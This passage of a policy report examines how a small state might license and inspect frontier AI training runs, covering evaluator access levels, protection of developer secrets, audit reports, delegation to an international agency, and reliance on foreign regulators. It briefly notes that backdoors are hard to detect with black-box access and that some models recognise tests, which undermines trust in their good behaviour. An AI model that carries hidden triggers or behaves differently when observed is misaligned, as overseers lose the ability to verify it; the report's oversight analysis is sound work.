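| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train it further on their own data and see some of its internal workings | Share of hazardous material in the data, test methods, error rates of safety filters | A significant jump in capability |
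| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change its internal states, and test its safety filters separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the data | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Testers with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the questions users might ask. When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, they may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing, so they benefit from a version that has not been trained to refuse. With grey-box access, they can train the model on hazardous material and see whether a hidden ability appears. They can also read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which gives a more precise estimate from fewer questions. With white-box access, they can change the model's internal states, which has exposed dangerous abilities that questioning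 missed.

Extra paperwork is a poor substitute for access to the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that testers who can only question a model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, even if they have the complete training data. Deeper access also helps little unless testers have time to use it.

The agreement should list each permitted kind of access rather than name a level, because sources define the levels differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, use the same three levels but put a model's raw reasoning at AL2. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access. They also separate permission to read the weights from permission to change them, and the agreement should do the same.

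By these criteria a licence calls for AL3, because the ministry's decision depends on the results. Evaluators have usually had much less access. In the 2025 cases that Charnock and colleagues examined, outside testers were often limited to black-box access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's voluntary code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. METR, an American evaluator, had to accept OpenAI's word that its own results didn't contradict METR's findings. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to trust.

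The EU's legal powers now go well beyond that practice. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, which under the July regulation can include source code, weights, the machines that host the model and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. A developer that refuses faces a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, although officials may first hold a structured dialogue with it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

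A small state could copy these powers into its own law, but few developers would fear losing its market. The state has more influence during training, when it can withhold chips and electricity. That influence fades once the developer has a finished model and a copy of the weights abroad. The ministry should therefore settle the terms of access before training begins.

The developer's home government could also block the inspectors' access. An order like the American one of June 2026, which barred non-citizens from two Anthropic models, would exclude most of the agency's inspectors. The agency would need that government's consent early, because a refusal halfway through the run would leave the ministry with an unfinished model and nobody to test it.

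### How to protect the developer's secrets

Inspectors with AL3 access would be an obvious target for spies. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, evasion of its safety limits, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the tests end. Their project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators rather than government regulators, but the agency would face the same risks. It would also work with many developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

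The main precaution is to let testers use a model without giving them a copy. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and testers work through an interface that offers only the functions they need. Inspectors in the invented case could use a secure room inside the data centre. Their accounts would expire on a set date, each team would see only what its task required, and a log would record every file anyone opened. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, many of them routine in other industries, can probably contain the risk, though some tools for private testing are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

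It matters who controls these precautions. The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. The European Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's testers. The Illinois approach protects trade secrets better, while the European one makes it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. The agency could get much of both benefits by keeping the access log itself and opening it to the developer only after a suspected leak.

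### The audit report and the three degrees of delegation

For the audit report, the ministry could start from the Illinois bill. The bill requires the auditor to describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, set out the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The ministry should also require a list of everything the agency was unable to check.

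The licensing procedure shouldn't copy the Illinois rules on redaction. DLA Piper points out that no state body there has an explicit right to an unredacted report. The ministry in this example would struggle to defend a refusal in court if it had based the decision on pages it hadn't seen. A few named officials should receive the full report, and the public should receive a redacted version.

The parties must also settle how far the agency's finding determines the outcome. There are three main possibilities:

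| Degree of delegation | Who decides | If the ministry does nothing | Who defends the decision on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency advises | Ministry | The developer gets no licence | Ministry |
| The finding binds unless the state overrides it | Agency, unless the ministry objects within, say, 30 days | The agency's finding takes effect | Ministry, with the agency's evidence |
| The agency issues the licence | Agency | The agency's decision stands | Agency, or the ministry in its place |

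Suppose the agency finds the developer's security too weak, but the minister wants the investment. If the agency only advises, the minister can grant the licence anyway. If the finding is binding unless the minister overrides it, the statute could require the minister to publish reasons for doing so. If the agency issues licences itself, the government would have to amend the statute or end the agreement before it could grant the licence.

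The most familiar arrangement is for outside experts to advise and the regulator to decide. In the EU, outside experts may do the testing, but the Commission takes the decisions. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's regulator review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Both regulators have their own staff who can question the experts' advice. A ministry without such staff might approve whatever the agency recommended, or leave its report unread while the developer waited.

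A finding that binds by default would prevent the delay and still let the government make the final decision. The statute could let the ministry refuse a licence freely but require it to publish its reasons when it grants one against the agency's finding. A wrong refusal mostly harms the developer, the operator and the state's own economy, whereas a wrong approval may harm people in other countries. For a government with only a handful of officials, this seems the best of the three options.

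Having the agency issue licences itself would be simplest for developers, who could expect similar treatment in every country that used the service. But the host state would have to enforce a decision it hadn't made, and its courts might have no power to review it.

### Monitoring, incidents and suspension

During training, the agency would read the meters and test checkpoints at agreed points, perhaps at 1, 3 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the developer would reach on about days 15, 44 and 87. American reporting schedules would be too slow for this. According to the National Law Review, New York's regulator wants summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so a 90-day run could finish before the first summary arrived.

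Suppose that on day 50 the developer discovers that an intruder has copied a checkpoint. Under the Illinois bill, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The licence in this example would need to cover theft even before any harm occurs, because the harm might come months later and in another country.

The deadline also affects how much more training the developer can do before it must report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The developer could use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for further training in 72 hours, some 3% of the planned total, and 10^25 in 15 days, which equals the EU's threshold. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois require the developer to tell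 a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The agency would recommend a suspension, but the ministry would have to order it. The EU rules offer an example for emergencies, since they let the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. In the hypothetical case, officials could stop the training by cutting the power, but they couldn't recover weights that had already been copied off-site. The licence would therefore have to restrict outgoing copies from the first day.

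A mistaken suspension that left the chips idle for three weeks would cost the operator about $20 million in revenue, or $960,000 a day, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. A government with a small treasury might hesitate to act if it had to pay compensation. The statute could limit what the state owed if it had followed an agency finding in good faith. The operator would need similar protection against claims from the developer for obeying the order.

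The developer could appeal to the host state's courts, but it would need to know the case against it, which might include other companies' secrets. The EU handles this by showing unredacted files to a small number of named outside lawyers and experts, who may use them only for the case. The Commission must also give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. A small state could adopt both rules, but its judges would still need someone to explain the evidence. The agreement should oblige the agency's inspectors to testify, because the ministry would have no other witnesses who had seen the model.

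The licence for the run would expire when the run ended, while the operator's and developer's licences would come up for renewal. New York requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The invented state should also require a new application for further training, which could give an existing model new abilities.

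Each renewal would be a chance to transfer work to the ministry. Its staff could begin with filings and meter readings, move on to data centre inspections, and leave model testing until last, if they took it over at all. The agency would lend experts during the transfer, as Trager and colleagues suggest. If the agency withdrew before the transfer was complete, it would have to give notice and leave its records with the ministry. Otherwise the state would again have no one who knew how to inspect the data centre.

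### A country that hosts no computing

A second invented state has no data centre. The same developer wants to sell the finished model there as a health advice assistant, and the ministry must decide whether to allow it. The ministry could forbid sales and keep the product out of public clinics, but determined users could still reach it through a foreign connection. If the developer had published the weights, people could run the model on their own machines and a refusal would achieve little.

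Much of the technical work would already be done. If the developer consented and the model hadn't changed, the agency could reuse its results on weapons and cyberattacks from the first state. The new work would be testing in local languages. Dias cites estimates of 1,500 to 3,000 languages in Africa and about 1,200 in Southeast Asia. For a health assistant, the agency would test whether the advice was as accurate in each local language as in English, and whether the safeguards still worked.

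An English test has to be adapted as well as translated, as Indian evaluators found when they reworked a standard bias test. They first removed, changed and added question templates by hand, and human annotators checked whether the questions made sense in India. The evaluators then machine-translated the questions into seven Indian languages and had human translators check the results. They also had to devise new measures of bias before starting the experiments, in which a language model judged the answers. Dias reports that assurance work can take several months or more, and that access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars before the testers pay for computing.

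The agency could supply the computing and the statistics, but it would need local people to write and check the questions. They should also mark a sample of the answers themselves, because a language model that is weak in the local language may judge the answers poorly. Countries that share a language could divide the work. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could use many of the same questions in Swahili, although health advice would have to match each country's medical guidance.

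Black-box access would be enough for most of the tests, since the ministry mainly needs to know what residents would be told. A developer would therefore have little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy. But it might decide that a small market wasn't worth months of testing and withdraw, leaving residents without the product or using it unofficially. The ministry could reduce that risk by allowing a limited trial in a few clinics while the tests continued.

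Here the agency should probably only advise. It can measure how often the assistant gives wrong advice in each language, but whether that error rate is acceptable depends partly on how many people have no doctor to ask instead. The licence would name the version the agency had tested, and a major update would require running the questions again. Retesting should be much cheaper than the first round because the questions would already exist.

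## The case for national bodies, and the case for relying on other regulators

In the health assistant example, the agency supplied the computing and statistics, while local people wrote the questions and marked the answers. A government that has to find those people anyway might prefer to employ them itself. It might also leave the hardest tests to another country's institute and use the results. National institutes and foreign test results already exist, so proponents of the agency have to show what it would add.

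### Building a body at home

Dias makes the fullest case for national capacity, drawing on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Dias mainly argues that testers can't judge an AI system without knowing where and how people will use it. Indian evaluators, for example, had to rework the standard bias test. A model could do well on the original version and still rank job applicants by the caste their surnames suggest.

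Safeguards have similar gaps. In 2025 public bodies from eight countries and the EU tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, for five kinds of harm, such as help with violent crime. They found that the safeguards worked less well in languages other than English, and that machine translation of the test questions was not good enough. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech ran into the same problem with an international safety benchmark. Tattle brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, who wrote or adapted about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

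An international agency could pay for work like this, but only if it knew the problem existed. Permanent local staff are more likely to notice a harm that nobody abroad has identified.

They would also be useful for much more than frontier models. Governments mostly need to check ordinary software for hiring, lending or diagnosis, which existing law often covers. Nigeria has no AI evaluation body on record, yet its consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for breaking local data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

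Dias recommends five strategies: decide what needs checking, choose methods that suit local conditions, build skills and infrastructure, set requirements, and cooperate with other countries. A national risk assessment would come first. Countries short of money would concentrate on critical uses such as health care and finance, and on checks of how organisations manage AI, which are easier than testing a model. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already describes how to manage AI well. A ministry that followed this plan would probably review the procedures of organisations such as hospitals years before it examined a model's weights.

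### What stands in the way

Dias puts the initial funding for AI trust and safety at only about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. By comparison, Canada's institute received $36.5 million in 2025, the EU's $51 million, Britain's $65 million and America's $82 million. India and Brazil have more ChatGPT users than any country except the United States, so most countries with no evaluation body would presumably spend even less.

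Many of the people Dias interviewed saw computing as a major obstacle, though it may not be the worst one for simple tests. HELM, a Stanford project that compared 30 models, spent about $38,000 on access to closed models and used 19,500 chip-hours to run the open ones. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price assumed earlier for the invented data centre, the chips would add $39,000. Most ministries could afford that, but HELM only puts questions to models and scores the answers. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself takes much more computing. The British AI Security Institute has shown that limits on computing change how capable AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, appear in tests. A ministry that limited computing to save money might therefore wrongly conclude that a model was harmless.

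Skilled staff are harder to recruit and keep. Both Dias and the Tony Blair Institute describe a brain drain to better-paid jobs abroad. A new institute could train a good tester and lose that person to a foreign company within a year or two.

Laws can also restrict access to data. Kenya's data protection law, and rules elsewhere in the region that keep data inside a country, forced AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, to use costly methods that leave personal data on local devices. Dias thinks that anonymising the data could have protected people just as well for a fraction of the price. American law also stops companies from giving users' private communications to foreign authorities without a suitable agreement between the governments. An international agency would face the same laws, although it could negotiate once for many countries.

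National regulators also face pressure from companies and their governments. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and Dias expects that a poorer country, especially one dependent on aid, would find such threats much harder to withstand. The Tony Blair Institute recounts that India's technology ministry told companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, which was close to a licence for deployment, then dropped the requirement after the industry objected. India backed down despite having officials and a huge market. An agency that applied the same standards in forty countries might give a small state some protection, because a company could less easily single that state out.

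### Capacity as part of an international bargain

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, wants both national capacity and international testing. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, he proposed an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to the news site iAfrica. (BRICS is a group of eleven large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil.) The proposal also calls for simultaneous investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. Its other elements are human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

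That last element makes the proposal different from most calls for oversight of frontier models, because it treats capacity as something developing countries should receive in return for accepting common rules. The proposal also partly supports the case for an international body, since, as iAfrica points out, no African state could evaluate frontier models alone. But a BRICS mechanism would have trouble getting access to the strongest American models, because their developers are outside the group and Washington has been reluctant to let even close allies see some of them early.

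South Africa's record shows how hard it would be to build the domestic capacity to test AI. In April it withdrew a draft AI policy that cited nonexistent academic works. An expert panel has been rewriting the policy, with a new draft due to reach the cabinet in November and public consultation planned for January 2027. Even if that timetable holds, South Africa would still need a law, a budget and staff before it could test anything.

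Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, and they ask for less. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), published in September, they say developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but they don't say who should test for a country that has no institute. They ask the UN to assemble a common baseline from existing standards, so that each government can see what others already require and decide what to build itself. Costa Rica wrote its own AI strategy this way.

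Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also propose a trust fund and a few cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries would let companies try out products under joint supervision. The trust fund would pay for poorer countries to attend negotiations, but not for testers. The UN's planned Global Fund for AI comes closer to funding testers, since it is meant to give every country a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, but Dias urges its designers to make testing a central part of it.

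The usual reply is that building capacity takes years, while new models arrive every few weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Training can start quickly. The non-profit AI Safety Asia has given Indonesian officials courses lasting two to four days, but these help officials write policy and aren't expected to produce model testers.

This reply supports the agency less than it seems to, because the agency would also take years to set up. A government without its own institute today has no agency to call on either, and the money it spends on staff will be useful whether or not the agency ever opens. The stronger objection to national bodies is that even excellent testers in Accra or Lima might have no way to make an American company show them an unreleased model.

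### Using another regulator's work

Reliance avoids both problems if a regulator elsewhere has the staff and access. Medicines regulators have developed the practice in the most detail. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance distinguishing reliance from recognition, under which a regulator accepts another authority's decision as sufficient. Regulators can also split an application and share their findings. Where no suitable national assessment exists, a country may be able to use the WHO's prequalification of the product.

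A regulator that relies on foreign work still has to choose an authority whose standards it trusts and obtain the full assessment, preferably including any unpublished parts. It also has to confirm that the product sold at home is the one the foreign authority assessed. Then it examines whatever differs locally, such as whether a vaccine will survive storage in a hot climate.

Checking that the product is the same would be difficult for AI. A tablet has a fixed recipe, but a developer can change a model's safety filters or hidden instructions overnight without changing its name. A company that builds a product on the model may remove some safeguards or add others. The ministry would need the developer to state which version the foreign institute tested and to report any later change. If anyone can download a model's weights, a foreign test is good evidence of what the original can do, but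 much weaker evidence about the altered copies in circulation.

Countries that want to rely on other regulators also have little to rely on so far. Most AI institutes issue findings rather than approvals of the kind medicines regulators issue. The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 40% of the 24 countries it covered had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30% had them for a group of functions that includes recognising one another's certificates. Its sample leans towards richer countries, so the shares worldwide are probably lower.

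### What Britain has offered

The British institute is the most obvious authority for other countries to rely on. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Every country where people use GPT-5 benefited from that work without asking for it. This is a strong argument for letting a few good institutes test for dangers that are the same everywhere.

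In 2026 Britain made several offers to share its expertise. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters in April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May Britain signed an agreement with Australia that includes sharing information on new capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). A joint statement with Germany followed in June. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026), also refers to sharing best practice with research bodies "across the world's major economies".

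These partners have institutes or are setting them up, so they have staff who can use what Britain sends. A ministry with no technical staff may get little from a description of good testing practice. It needs a finding about a particular model, written so that it can support a legal decision.

An agreement in November went some way towards that. Nine governments, including Britain, Sierra Leone and Bahrain, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also want existing networks to help make results comparable and accessible to countries in different regions. At the same meeting the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise, according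 to Libnanews (2026). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable and no penalties for signatories that fail to deliver.

A repository would help Sierra Leone's government more than anything else now available to it. But it would leave out the sensitive findings, which are often the ones that matter most for a licence. A public summary might report that a model's safeguards against weapons questions had improved, but it would probably not describe the remaining weaknesses, because that would help people exploit them.

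### The risk of losing access

Any country that relies on Britain to test AI models also depends on Britain's access to them, which others can cut off. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the White House's reported request in September to keep new models from British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It quotes an American official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model". The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the ban wasn't complete. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

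So the interruption lasted a few weeks at most. During those weeks, a country that relied on British results would have had none for the newest models, and it would have had no standing to complain to the US government. It could have blocked the models until the results arrived, but users would have found ways around the block.

Joint testing by several governments would make such a country less dependent on one supplier. France proposed this in the G7 but did not win American support, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which cites Politico. In September and October, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had asked the other members to form a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The US government wanted to finish its own assessment first, and an American official called the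 plan vague and potentially bureaucratic. France intended to try again in December. An international agency would need the same American cooperation and could not count on getting it.

### The European Union as a regional regulator

The EU has gone furthest in pooling supervision. Its AI Office directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It also covers AI systems those developers build on their own models, and AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Malta therefore needs people who can check the AI in a Maltese bank, but not people who can test a frontier model.

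Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers over models, in force since August, as among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

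The AI Office used the formal powers within a month, sending binding requests for information on 29 August to developers, including some of the most advanced. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. A small country acting alone might have waited a long time for a reply, whereas the AI Office could ask on behalf of a market of about 450 million people.

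Member states are far behind in setting up their part of the system. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI products on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private bodies that inspect some products. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, found that nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had made partial progress, and six had named none.

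Politico found that sixteen states were still late by November, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Ten had made only preliminary decisions and six had not chosen any authorities. The exact number is uncertain because the story lists Hungary among the six, although the Future of Life Institute had already recorded a Hungarian decree naming both authorities. Member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late states.

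Naming an authority is much easier than building one. Finland gave the work to existing regulators, including its energy and medicines agencies, and Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner. If more than half of the EU's members missed the deadline for naming authorities by over a year, a poor country starting from nothing will probably take much longer to open a working institute. The delays also show an advantage of pooling, because supervision of frontier models began on time while many governments were still deciding who should supervise everything else.

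Countries outside the EU get some benefit from the AI Act. One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies paying for AI checks in developing countries are mostly those with international clients, and that they pay because of rules such as the Act. But an outside government can't ask the AI Office to investigate on its behalf, and it has no right to see the confidential file. A developer might also offer Europeans a safer version than the one it sells elsewhere.

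### How aviation lets a state hand over its job

Aviation has regional bodies, which ICAO calls regional safety oversight organisations, that do more for their members than share information. Some mainly train staff and lend inspectors, as the Pacific Aviation Safety Office does for island states with too few aircraft to keep a full inspectorate busy. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority acts as the regulator for six small countries. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, each state remains responsible for safety even when a regional body does the work.

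EU aviation law contains the closest legal model for the AI agency. Under Article 64 of Regulation 2018/1139, a member state can ask the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to take over certification, oversight and enforcement for any of the companies, aircraft or aerodromes in its charge. It can also ask another member state. Before the transfer, the two sides must agree which tasks will move and how to hand over the records. Once EASA accepts, it becomes the competent authority and the state is no longer responsible for those tasks under EU law. The state can later take the tasks back.

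Article 65 lets certain companies make the request instead. For example, an airline with a large share of its staff and facilities in other member states can ask for EASA as its regulator. The AI equivalent would be a company that runs data centres in six African countries and wants to deal with one inspectorate. Operators might like this option, but a government could fairly object that the company was choosing its own regulator.

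| | Article 64 | The agency for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | An EU member state | Any host state without its own experts |
| What the state hands over | Certification, oversight and enforcement | Technical work, and perhaps licensing |
| Who enforces | EASA, or the state that accepts | The host state |
| Which rules apply | One EU rulebook | The host state's statute and the agency's standards |
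| Who hears a challenge | For EASA's decisions, its board of appeal and the EU courts | The host state's courts, unless the agency has immunity |

EASA can take over a national regulator's job because both already apply the same rules, and courts can overturn EASA's decisions. The AI agency, however, would have to work under a different statute in each country. The AI Act seems to have no general option like EASA's Article 64, though a state that can't find anyone to supervise AI products would have good reason to use one.

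### Africa and Southeast Asia

Other regions have begun to cooperate on AI, mostly through guidance and shared tools. The African Union's continental strategy encourages governments to amend existing laws and adopt rules based on risk. iAfrica reports that the African Union's commission signed an agreement on 7 September 2026 with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, covering AI, cybersecurity and technical standards. This could help countries agree on what to test for, but someone would still have to do the testing.

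The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) provides a risk assessment template in its guide on AI governance and recommends that companies test systems rigorously before using them. Singapore has done most of the practical work. It ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from across the region tried, in their own languages, to make models produce unwanted outputs, and its researchers have built a set of tests for several Southeast Asian languages. A Cambodian or Laotian ministry could use such tools instead of developing its own.

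For an ASEAN or African body to have powers like the AI Office's, its members would have to pass similar laws, pay for joint staff and accept decisions made in another capital. They would also need a market that developers were afraid to lose. Southeast Asia might have one if its governments acted together, but they have different alliances and ambitions for their own AI industries. An inspectorate that lent staff on request, like the Pacific aviation office, would be easier to agree on and could start with a few members.

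### Accredited private auditors

A government could instead leave the checking to private firms and decide only which firms are qualified to do it. Dias considers private testing essential in developing countries because many public agencies there lack the money and expertise to do it themselves. A national accreditation body would confirm that an auditor was competent, the auditor would examine the company, and the regulator would act on the report. Brazil's AI bill would let regulators accredit auditors.

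This would be quicker than building a full institute, and the auditors could come from anywhere. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers from nine places. One tester, Asenion, is based in Canada and Sweden and examined a Taiwanese company's recruitment software for use in Southeast Asia. The two companies had to adapt international standards to the region, which suggests that a foreign firm can learn local requirements if someone pays for its time.

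But private auditing needs a competent public body behind it. In the EU, a notifying authority has to approve the private inspection bodies, and in June many member states hadn't yet named one. The EU also uses these bodies for a limited range of AI, mainly some biometric systems, and products that already needed an outside inspection, such as certain machines. In poorer countries, certification bodies are short of staff and money, and one of Dias's interviewees said they were not ready to add AI to their work. If a country sets its professional standards too high, it may exclude the few local testers it has and leave the market to foreign firms.

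Unless the law compels a developer to cooperate, auditors too get only the access to a frontier model that the developer chooses to give them. A developer that pays the auditor may also influence the findings. A ministry could hire the auditor instead, but it would still need someone who can tell a thorough report from a superficial one.

### Who would inspect the building

A country that uses AI but doesn't develop it could meet most of its needs by combining these options. Its government could rely on foreign tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, pay local people to test in local languages, and let existing regulators oversee AI in banks and clinics. It would not be guaranteed the foreign results on time. An international agency wouldn't fully solve that problem, because it too would depend on access that the developer's home government could block.

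A country with a large data centre needs to know who is renting, say, 20,000 chips there, and whether the customer is the one named on the contract. Foreign model tests, such as the British institute's, don't cover this, and a neighbouring regulator will have had no reason to visit the site. The host state could train a small inspectorate, which would be much easier than learning to test frontier models, or hire a security firm to count chips and read logs.

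The agency's main advantage over a hired firm would be that it works in several countries, which would help it notice a training run split across borders. Other governments would probably also trust its findings more than those of a contractor chosen by the host state. A regional inspectorate could offer some of these benefits if the right countries joined, but it would miss any chips the developer rented on another continent.

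## The sovereignty case against an international licensing authority

To follow a training run across borders, an inspectorate has to work in several countries at once, and a government may refuse to admit it however good the inspectors are. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has already said it does not want an international AI regulator.

### The American objection

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France called the meeting. The invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio called for frontier AI licensing,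 according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The American speaker, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Kratsios mainly argued that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He considered new global structures unnecessary because his government had already worked with leading developers on testing, set up clearinghouses for repairing software vulnerabilities and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses. He also defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies shouldn't need a regulator's approval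 before building something.

He also argued to the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted UN bodies to share best practices so that countries could build capacity at home.

In February, Kratsios had made a case aimed more directly at poorer countries, arguing that AI policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, according to New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. The argument has some merit, since a start-up can afford an audit less easily than Google can. At an AI summit in New Delhi that month, he defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, without first trying to build everything at home, according to The Telegraph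 India's *We reject global AI governance*. On this view, a country loses sovereignty by having too little AI, so an inspectorate that delayed its data centre by six months would make it less sovereign.

The American government also has a commercial reason to object. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an American executive order on AI exports that aims to have the whole world adopt American technology, standards and governance models. An agency that licensed companies in forty countries would control American developers' access to customers there. That doesn't refute Kratsios's argument, but Washington would probably keep objecting even if all forty governments had asked for the agency.

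The United States doesn't reject every international arrangement. Before the Council met, American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The United States might therefore tolerate an agency that trained inspectors and shared test methods. But it would have strong reason to oppose conditional market access, because it has no licensing system for an IAIO to certify and American products might be shut out.

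Other governments at the meeting were more open to international rules, though Russia came close to the American position. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the Russian and French views, and the Russian technology site CNews reported the Chinese one. The British view comes from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

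| Government | Who should set the rules | What governments should do together |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Each country's own representatives | Share best practices |
| Russia | Each state, at national level | Hold talks between governments, based on consensus |
| China | Governments, by consensus | Create institutions, technical standards and emergency measures |
| France | Governments, within the UN | Write common rules and strengthen oversight |
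| Britain | Governments, working with industry | Agree a single set of principles and standards |

In these accounts, none of the five governments asked for an international body that would license companies.

### Rules from elsewhere and inspectors from abroad

Governments with little AI industry of their own object instead that others write the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not be "the mere recipients of standards and norms" they had little part in shaping. That week the prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave such countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

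Neither was discussing an agency that audits companies on request, and they might well prefer one to the present arrangement, but their complaint would also apply to it. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO write its standards with national regulators. Countries that need the service have no AI regulator to send, so those most dependent on the inspectors would have the least influence over what the inspectors checked. Many are also new to discussions of AI. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to UN News. A standard written without them could cover biological weapons in detail but omit how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

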